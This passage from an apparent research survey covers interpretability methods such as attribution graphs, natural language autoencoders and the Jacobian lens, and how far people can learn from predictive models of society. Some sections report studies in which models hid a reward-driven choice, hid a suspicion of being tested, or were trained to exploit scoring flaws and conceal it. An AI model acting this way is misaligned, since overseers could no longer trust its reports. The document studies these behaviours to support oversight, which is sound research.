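The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each word. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues achieved an error of 11.5 per cent on a smaller research model with 18 layers. When they replaced all of that model's neurons with the transcoder, it chose the same next word as the original half the time, on prompts where the original was right but not very confident. The small errors at each layer accumulate. Error nodes correct for this on a single prompt by adding back the unexplained activity. When the researchers gave Haiku a disguised request for malicious software, almost every node on the disguised words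 was an error node, and they couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

The arrows predict fairly well how features affect one another. When Ameisen and colleagues deleted features from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those the graphs implied. Predictions were reasonably accurate for the next layer but much worse for layers far beyond it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

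Ameisen and colleagues give one example of how quickly an explanation improves as it gets longer, using a very simple prompt in which the model completed an acronym. Their explanation is a graph, and their completeness score measures how much of the input to its important points the graph accounts for.

| Points kept in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
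| 236 | 0.87 |

A reader can follow a graph of 27 points, but it leaves out a lot. Making it almost nine times as large raises the score by only half. If the graph for an acronym needs more than 200 points, one for a forecast about pension reform will probably need many more.

The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B. The graph traced the answer to features marking B as the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention. A graph of a social forecast could easily have the same problem. If an analyst gives a model ten news reports, the main judgement may be which report to take seriously, and the graph wouldn't explain that choice.

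### Naming the parts doesn't explain how they interact

A thousand readable features form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Even the 235 features active at one word in Haiku form 27,495 pairs. Most of these combinations may not matter, but a list of the features' names doesn't show which ones do.

Suppose a model puts the chance of a run on a bank at 1 per cent in normal times. The forecast is 3 per cent if there is a rumour that the bank is in trouble, 2 per cent if its deposits are uninsured, and 40 per cent if both are true. The interaction is the part that the separate effects don't explain:

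interaction = (both) − (rumour only) − (uninsured only) + (neither) = 40 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 36 points

Someone who knew both features and had measured each alone would expect 4 per cent. An attribution graph can also hide the interaction, because the influences on a feature add up. Say the "bank run" feature becomes active only when its total input reaches 5, and the rumour and the lack of insurance supply 3 each. The graph would show two equal arrows, and a reader might not realise that removing either one would switch the feature off completely.

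Features can also duplicate each other. If two of them carry the news of the rumour, deleting either one alone may change nothing.

The number of interactions to study becomes manageable if most of them are weak. If each of the thousand features interacted strongly with only ten others, there would be 5,000 links to study instead of half a million. Attribution graphs give some support for this on single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues could usually remove about 90% of a graph's nodes and lose only a fifth of the behaviour it explained. But other prompts may depend on different nodes.

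Modules would also help. If the features fell into 20 groups of 50, and each group affected the others only through one summary, there would be 24,500 pairs inside the groups and 190 between them, about a twentieth of the original total. Such a system would be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, and Haiku has something like this for addition. For 36 + 59, one pathway computes the last digit, 5, another estimates the size of the answer, and the two combine to give 95. Reuse makes such a module more valuable because people need to understand it only once, and Lindsey and colleagues found the same addition features active in quite different contexts. Elsewhere they mostly found several mechanisms running in parallel, some cooperating and some competing. Their most consistent finding was the model's complexity, and they say that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe it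 faithfully.

People also need summaries at more than one level, as an economist can discuss unemployment without listing everyone who is out of work. Present methods tend to produce pieces at a single level, often a very specific one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", expecting to find a feature for saying that word, but no feature was active in all twelve. Larger transcoders made more faithful copies but tended to split features more finely. A broad feature can also have gaps, such as one for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Some researchers are now training autoencoders whose features come in nested levels. For now, the Anthropic team groups features by hand, which takes a lot of work and loses information.

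The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. In the addition experiments, the researchers checked their labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found many mistakes. For example, they had mislabelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers can't check a label like "resentment of elites" this way, because there is no table of right answers for it.

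### Should researchers aim lower?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that large AI models are complex systems, more like the weather or a mind than a machine with separate parts. They doubt that anyone can reduce such a system to mechanisms simple enough for people to follow, and prefer to study larger patterns of activity from the top down. The evidence from Haiku fits their view fairly well, because better tools have mainly revealed more detail. But it doesn't show that the effort must fail, since these tools are only a few years old and their makers may be able to fix several known faults.

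A more practical complaint is that interpretability research has had little effect outside its own field. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), who work in the field, take this complaint seriously in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They want researchers to judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible and to compare it with simpler alternatives. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" programme, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from a "pragmatic" one, which concentrates on particular safety tasks.

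A partial map can still answer a particular question, or at least rule out some answers, and this is the best reply to the critics. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply 5 by a cosine that it couldn't calculate, and told it that somebody had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku wrote out a calculation in which the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match. A finance minister who mentions the growth figure she hopes for might get a forecast produced the same way, and checking for this wouldn't require understanding the rest of the model.

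Such checks are much better at finding a problem than at ruling one out. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a forecasting model relies on something unacceptable, such as ethnicity, and has a method that would reveal this a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 16 per cent. A method that caught nine cases in ten would lower it to about 2 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues say that a clean result from their own tools would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed the problem.

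### What a model of society would add

An attribution graph explains how a model gets from one prompt to one next word. Many of the things that matter in a society, such as the share of depositors who have heard a rumour, don't belong to any particular word. To find that share inside a model, researchers would have to describe the same situation in many ways, raise the share from 10 to 90 per cent, and look for an internal quantity that rises with it whatever the wording. Changing that quantity should then alter every forecast that depends on it, including those for withdrawals, share prices and the government's response. The quantity might not be a single direction. Pierucci and colleagues describe work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside a language model. A method that looks for separate directions could break such a shape into pieces that make little sense alone.

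Social forecasts also extend over time. A model that describes a crisis week by week may write a thousand words, each with its own graph. Researchers would need to follow a variable such as public trust from one graph to the next, through both the model's activations and the text it has already written. Ameisen and colleagues found that connections that hold across prompts were mostly hard to understand, even though these don't involve following a variable over time.

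Feedback is harder still, as when withdrawals and falling asset prices drive each other in a bank run. The calculation behind a single word has no loops, so a model might compute several rounds of the process in sequence, or it might have learned that rumours plus uninsured deposits usually end in a run. Both methods could give the same forecast for an ordinary crisis, but only a model that computes the rounds is likely to predict what happens when a central bank promises to buy the assets at a fixed price. To tell which method a model uses, researchers could weaken its internal representation of falling prices partway through the calculation and check whether the withdrawals it computes later shrink.

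This work can begin without a superhuman model. A research team could write a simulation of depositors and banks, train a network to predict its behavior, and check whether decomposition recovers the variables and loops they wrote. Bal and Menon's team could catch misleading features because they had built their own test cases, and a simulated society would offer the same advantage.

Researchers studying a model trained on real societies would have to check their map against the model and the model against the world. Suppose the map shows that deposit insurance weakens the effect of rumours, and interventions on the model confirm that it works this way. Researchers could then test the model in a country that raises its insurance limit after the model's training ends. Depositors who gain cover should calm down more than those who already had it. If they don't, the map may still describe the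 model accurately while the model is wrong about depositors.

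## Can a model's internal states be put into words?

Taking a model apart leaves researchers with thousands of pieces to name and connect. It would be much quicker to have an AI system read the activations and describe them in English. An official who wants to know why a model expects a pension reform to fail could read a paragraph instead of a graph with hundreds of points. Researchers now have several ways of doing this, and the descriptions have helped them find real faults in models. But they also contain many false statements, which are hard to spot because they read as well as the true ones.

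### From activations to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that an English description takes the place of the list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives the activations from one layer at one position in a text and writes four or five short notes about them. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only those notes and has to reproduce the activations:

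activations → description → reconstructed activations

Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original, and it adjusts the reconstructor to get closer still. The measure of success is the share of the variation in the activations that survives:

share surviving = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average)

If guessing the average leaves an error of 10 and the reconstruction leaves an error of 3, the reconstruction removes 0.7 of the error. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure, which doesn't show what the reconstructions missed.

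It doesn't require readable English either, since any code that both copies share would work. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting far from that style. They also tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was apparently using the ordinary meaning of the words.

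The method is most useful when researchers don't know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker on very little evidence. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

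The tool may also keep working after a model is updated, even though Prama and colleagues found that further training could change which connections mattered for a bias. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder made for one model loses little accuracy on lightly retrained versions of it.

### A false description can pass the test

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the texts the model had been reading, they found many false claims. For example, a description of a passage about a Korean dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Longer training didn't reduce the share of false claims. Anyone can check these claims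 against the text, but nobody has a comparable record for checking claims about what the model expects or intends.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this kind of training can't ensure that descriptions are true, because reconstruction only requires a description to pick out the right state. They imagine a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and a description that lists those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to reconstruct the state. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

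Some training results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) fit this argument. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them during training. All the test scores rose at first. Later, the descriptions became less informative about the period a book came from and the method behind a maths answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction may crowd out details useful to an auditor. Directly rewarding true claims for a short time at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate. Doing so throughout training made them vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is seldom false.

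A description therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on reconstruction. The usual test is intervention. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found that features for Texas were active in the intermediate steps. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the label "Texas" were wrong.

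Natural language autoencoders allow a similar test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into activations:

change to the model = (reconstruction from the edited text) − (reconstruction from the original text)

In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting change to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. Small details of the prompt could also alter the behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state affected the choice, but say the experiment can't show whether that state was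 a belief about the reward or only a record of the instructions. Either way, an overseer would have learned that the reward was influencing the answer.

### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that doesn't need a second language model. Their *Jacobian lens* finds the words that a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. It calculates how a tiny change in one layer would alter the last layer, at the current word and every later one, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

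J = average of (change in the last layer ÷ change in this layer)

Multiplying a set of activations by J and then applying the model's normal last step gives each word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words serve as the description.

The averaging separates what a pattern stands for from what it leads to in one conversation. A pattern for rain may make "yes" more likely when someone has asked whether to take an umbrella, and "no" more likely when they have asked whether a match will go ahead. Over many prompts these effects should largely cancel out, while the effect on the word "rain" remains.

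Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the activity they can build from a few of these word patterns, usually 25 at most. In one experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". The lens also picked up steps that the model never wrote down. While copying a sentence about a painting, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently, and the lens showed "nine" and then "seven".

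The J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activations. When it was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, grammar and recall of simple facts don't depend on it.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of outside views that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues highlight an experiment with a Spanish text. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said that the passage was in French but continued writing in Spanish. A word in the J-space can thus control what a model reports about a text, while other activity controls how the model continues it.

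Numbers can stay outside the J-space too. Language models count the characters in a line to help predict where it will end, but Dehaene and colleagues note that the count enters the J-space only when a task requires it. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to count silently, the lens showed "forty" for a line of 40 characters, along with 39, 41, 43, fifty and thirty. A model of society might similarly use a level of public distrust in its forecasts without that level appearing in the J-space.

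Pierucci and colleagues see the J-space as a concrete way to ask how much of a model's internal organisation is open to direct verbal access. But a representation outside the J-space may still correspond to a concept that humans have, such as a character count.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. It might show "distrust", but not "distrust of the ministry among people who rent". Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to help suggest hypotheses but also to produce many false positives, and he doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important.

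### Asking questions

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether that other model suspects it is being tested. The training examples need known answers, which often come from an instruction earlier in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several of these *activation oracles* and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by 10 per cent. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. The researchers found such errors harder to recognise than an autoencoder's, because an oracle can build a plausible answer from the question itself. If an official asks whether a forecast rests on public distrust, the oracle may answer yes partly because she mentioned it.

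The simplest method is to ask the model about itself. Gurnee and colleagues added the pattern for a concept, such as lightning, to a model's activations, told it that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it noticed. It named the right concept in most trials. But when they implanted nothing and made the model begin its reply by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". A confident report is therefore weak evidence of a model's internal state unless researchers already know what that state is.

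The researchers then tested which part of a concept's representation the model can report, using the task in which it thinks of an item and names it. On average, only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in these representations lay inside the J-space. They swapped one concept for another using different parts of the representation, and counted how often the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers.

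| Part that the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The word patterns alone | 88% |
| The part of the full representation inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

When they stopped the last kind of swap from affecting the J-space indirectly, the 5 per cent fell to zero. Models seem able to report on a small part of their activity and very little of the rest.

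A model's reports about how it reached an answer are even less reliable. Dehaene and colleagues note that Haiku's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with the parallel pathways it uses. People make similar mistakes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and the researchers then secretly switched the photographs. Many participants didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

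A model may also fail to report information it could use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a writer's native language and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. If an AI's model of society were superhuman, an overseer would have no stronger reader to use instead.

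Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is easy to read, but it isn't always the reasoning that produced the answer. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or added errors to it, often without changing the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If monitoring keeps getting harder, overseers will have to rely more on the internal methods, despite their faults.

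### When one AI explains another

AI systems do much of the explaining and checking in this work. In the study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a copy of the model wrote the descriptions, a smaller Claude model judged whether their claims were true, and two other Claude models carried out and graded a practice audit. A person who can't tell whether a description is true may ask a second AI to check it, but then she needs a reason to trust that one. A third wouldn't help much if all three came from the same company and made the same mistakes.

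People can interrupt this regress by checking samples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI grader to decide which descriptions indicated that a model suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. This is good evidence that the grader classified the descriptions as people would, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were true.

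Checking an explanation's predictions can be much easier than producing the explanation, and this is the best reply to the regress. Suppose an AI explains a forecasting model's answers. An overseer writes 20 new scenarios and uses the explanation to predict whether each forecast will rise or fall. If she gets 18 right, she has good reason to take the explanation seriously even without knowing how the AI arrived at it, since guessing would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts.

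For this to work, the explanation has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and the overseer has to choose the scenarios after the AI has committed itself. She also has to do better with the explanation than without it. The evidence so far on that last point is discouraging. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and others, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript alone. The overseer would also learn little about a financial panic from a perfect score on 20 ordinary scenarios that didn't include one.

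An overseer can test a claim about the model at any time by inventing situations, but to test a claim about society she has to wait for events. However, the model may treat an invented situation differently from a real one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 standard evaluations. On seven of those ten, its output never mentioned this suspicion.

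Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden aims, which are what overseers most want to find. Researchers can partly address this problem by planting an aim and seeing whether an auditor discovers it. In the practice audit, trainers had taught a version of Haiku to exploit known flaws in a scoring system and to conceal this. AI auditors with a natural language autoencoder could work out the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help. But the researchers knew the answer in advance, which they wouldn't if a model had acquired an aim by accident.

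### What "expects public distrust" leaves out

Suppose a ministry asks a learned model of society how many adults will sign up for a new digital identity card. The model forecasts 40 per cent, and a natural language autoencoder describes its state as "expects public distrust". This may be true, but it leaves out how many people are distrustful, whom they distrust, and when this affects what they do. Imagine that the model's calculation comes down to two formulas, where D is the percentage of adults who distrust the ministry:

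sign-up if the ministry handles registration = 70 − 0.5 × D

sign-up if post offices handle registration = 70 − 0.1 × D

| Who handles registration | Sign-up if D = 60 | Sign-up if D = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 40% | 45% |
| Post offices | 64% | 65% |

An official who has read only the one-line description might pay for an advertising campaign. If the campaign lowered distrust from 60 to 50 per cent, sign-up would rise by 5 points, while moving registration to post offices would raise it by 24 points. The description is equally true of all four forecasts in the table, so it can't help her choose.

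To find out whether an omission like this matters, her staff could write new versions of the question that vary the level of distrust and the place of registration. They would show one group of analysts the questions with the description and another group the questions alone, then ask both to predict the model's forecasts. If the first group did no better, the description would not have helped. If it did better when registration was at the ministry but not when it was at post offices, the description would probably be missing a condition.

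The staff could also change the description to "expects public trust", convert both versions into activations and add the difference to the model. For comparison, they could add random changes of the same size. If the edit removed all the distrust, the forecast should rise by 30 points when the ministry handles registration and by only 6 when post offices do. A gap like that would mean the description has to mention who handles registration.

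The staff could also repeat the Spanish experiment, replacing "distrust" with "confidence" in the J-space and then asking the model for its forecast and its reason. If it named confidence as the reason but still forecast 40 per cent, the word would be controlling the explanation while another part of the model produced the number.

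## Can people learn what only the model knows?

A good description of a model should let its readers predict or decide something they couldn't before. In several studies, people have extracted knowledge from models that predicted better than any existing theory. Some people turned that knowledge into a theory that others could read, and in one study chess grandmasters seem to have learned it from examples.

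### How much does a readable theory miss?

Anyone hoping to learn from a model first needs to know how much there is to learn. A theory's accuracy doesn't show this, because some behaviour is unpredictable with the information available. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55 per cent accuracy would be striking for predicting whether a stock will rise, and very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. They therefore compare a theory with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. *Completeness* is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that the theory captures:

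completeness = (baseline error − theory error) ÷ (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a naive rule, such as predicting that everyone has a 50 per cent chance of accepting an offer, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If a theory reduces the error to 0.19, and the lowest error achievable with the same information is 0.17, the theory is 75 per cent complete because it has achieved 0.06 of a possible 0.08 reduction.

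Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts the average outcome for each combination of inputs in the data. They found that cumulative prospect theory, a well-known account of how people value gambles, was 95 per cent complete, even though its squared error of 67.38 looks large. The best model they used of how people imitate random sequences, such as coin flips, was only 24 per cent complete. Improving much on prospect theory would take new information about the people or the gambles. The existing data on random sequences already contain regularities that the model does not capture.

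A lookup table needs many observations of each combination, so for richer data researchers often use a neural network as the benchmark. But the network may fall short of the best achievable accuracy, which would make theories look more complete than they are. If a better network cut the lowest error in the example from 0.17 to 0.15, the theory's completeness would fall from 75 to 60 per cent. A theory that now looks nearly complete might look much less so if the benchmark were a superhuman model.

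A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with *restrictiveness*, a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds that the original measure scores only the best-fitting version of a theory, so a theory's score does not fall if most of its possible settings predict badly. Completeness also depends on which cases are tested, so a theory of how depositors behave could be 95 per cent complete in ordinary years and far less complete in a panic.

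### People in simple games

In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) used completeness to find out what a network had learned that economists had missed. They studied games in which two players each choose between two options without seeing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine what each player earns. Each of 4,673 Americans played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback between games, which produced 93,460 decisions across 2,416 different games.

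Zhu and colleagues trained a network to predict these decisions from the eight possible payoffs in each game. On their scale, random guessing scores zero and the network scores 100 per cent. The first theory in the table, Nash equilibrium, assumes that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

| Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Players think one step ahead, make errors and dislike risk | 82% |
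| Players think two steps ahead, and how often they make errors depends on the game | 96% |
| The number of steps also depends on the game | 97% |

The theory in the second row uses the same number for how carefully people choose in every game. This number, η, appears in the formula:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−η × advantage of A))

The parameter η sets how strongly people favour the option that looks better. If A looks better than B by 4 points, 88 per cent of people choose A when η is 0.5, but only 60 per cent do when η is 0.1. In their more complete theories, Zhu and colleagues used a small neural network to set η from the payoffs. People followed their own interests closely in some games and only loosely in others.

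These theories are only partly readable. Each network inside them has about 180,000 weights.

 

Since η can differ from game to game, the formula alone could produce any share from 50 to 100 per cent for the option that looks better. Much of the theory's information is therefore in the networks that set η.

To find out what the networks had learned, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predicted η, using a method that keeps only the most useful ones. They combined these into a readable index of a game's complexity. It includes how many steps of reasoning the game requires, how hard its trade-offs are, how large and varied the payoffs are, and how unequal they are between the players.

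They then tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. People took longer and were less sure of their choices in games that the index rated as more complex. The correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, so the index accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation between games in each measure. The 96 per cent in the table is for the theory that still contains networks, so it doesn't show how well the readable index would do in their place.

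The main lesson is that people follow their interests less closely when a game is hard to think through. Researchers already had evidence of something similar in choices between lotteries. The network showed them how much the standard theories of games were missing, but they still had to work out what was missing.

### What judges see in a face

Economists had no comparable theory of how judges react to a defendant's face. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a network to predict from police photographs alone whether judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail defendants before trial. Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of predicted risk of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.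 The photographs accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

The network gave only a predicted chance of jail for each face. To learn what it was responding to, Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network to generate artificial faces, and altered them until the prediction rose or fell. They showed people pairs of these faces, let them practise guessing which one a judge would be more likely to jail, and asked what they had noticed. Many people mentioned grooming.

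This could have been a quirk of the artificial faces, so Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people rate real photographs for grooming. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed. When the researchers repeated the procedure to look for a feature other than grooming, people named a heavier or fuller face. Judges were also less likely to jail defendants with this feature.

The names may still not describe the judges' real reasons. A defendant may look unkempt because he is homeless or ill, and the judge may be responding to that. The network may also have found more features than the two that people identified.

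The method also benefits from people's skill with faces, since they can glance at two photographs and spot a difference they had never thought to look for. Two forecasts of how a country will respond to a tax don't come as pictures, so researchers would have to find a way to present them that makes the important difference easy to notice.

### Improving a theory with Centaur

Centaur covers a much wider range of behaviour. Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They took a language model with 70 billion weights and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment they compared, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than theories psychologists had designed for the task.

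Binz and colleagues used these predictions to improve a readable theory of one experiment, in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an initial theory, which was that people choose the product with more favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This theory predicted people's choices less accurately than Centaur did.

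Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted but the theory didn't. Some people had followed the most reliable expert even when the other product had more favourable ratings. When they changed the theory so that people weigh both considerations, it predicted about as well as Centaur.

They could have looked for the theory's mistakes in the raw data, but many of those would have come from people's unpredictable whims. If a stronger model can confidently predict a choice that the theory gets wrong, the theory has probably missed a pattern. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* describes how Agrawal and colleagues used the same idea in earlier work, adjusting simple models until their predictions approached those of a complex one.

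Critics question how far Centaur resembles a human mind. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to choose option A, and reported that Centaur often still gave the answers expected in the original task. This suggests that it may rely on patterns in the test materials instead of following the instructions. Namazova and colleagues, in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), accept that Centaur predicts well, but found that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from people's.

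These are serious objections to using Centaur in place of human participants. They matter less for the improved theory, because researchers can check it against people's choices without relying on Centaur. The theory is a modest discovery, because it combines two considerations that psychologists already knew about.

### Teaching grandmasters

In these three cases, the final explanation used ordinary ideas. The clearest test of whether experts can learn a less familiar idea from a machine comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without studying human games. It uses a network to judge positions and suggest moves, and a search to look through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge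 gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations. To find one without human labels, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred with weaker sequences it had considered. They looked for a direction that involved as few activations as possible and along which the preferred sequence scored higher at each step.

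Suppose there are three activations. Along the preferred continuation, their values are (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 2). Along a weaker one, they are (2, 3, 4) and then (4, 1, 1). Only the second activation is higher at both steps of the preferred continuation, so a direction that measures only that activation would qualify. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

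Many of these candidates would have been familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each candidate, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student learned more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement for a suitable student removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

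They then kept only concepts they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

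| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these gains, ties and losses can't give a standard error below about 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain would still be more than twice the corrected error.

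A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would help show whether the players learned a particular concept or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

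In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, tempting Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. On this concept, the grandmaster improved from zero to two correct out of four.

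Schut and colleagues say it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept. The grandmaster may have learned to recognise good moves of this type without being able to say what they share. That skill is useful to a player, but an official who learned to anticipate a model's forecasts in this way might not be able to explain them to a court or a parliament.

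### Why society is harder

Chess has fixed rules, and a computer can play out the consequences of a move in seconds, so researchers can produce as many new examples as they need. AlphaZero also plays better than any human, so a player who agrees with it has probably found a strong move. Agreeing with a model of society shows only that someone has learned the model, which may be wrong.

Testing what the learner knows about society itself can take a long time, because even good forecasts are often wrong. Suppose a new concept raises an analyst's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 60 to 65 per cent. Researchers would need about 1,500 forecasts made with the concept and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. They could collect that many forecasts about daily prices, but bank panics and constitutional crises are too rare.

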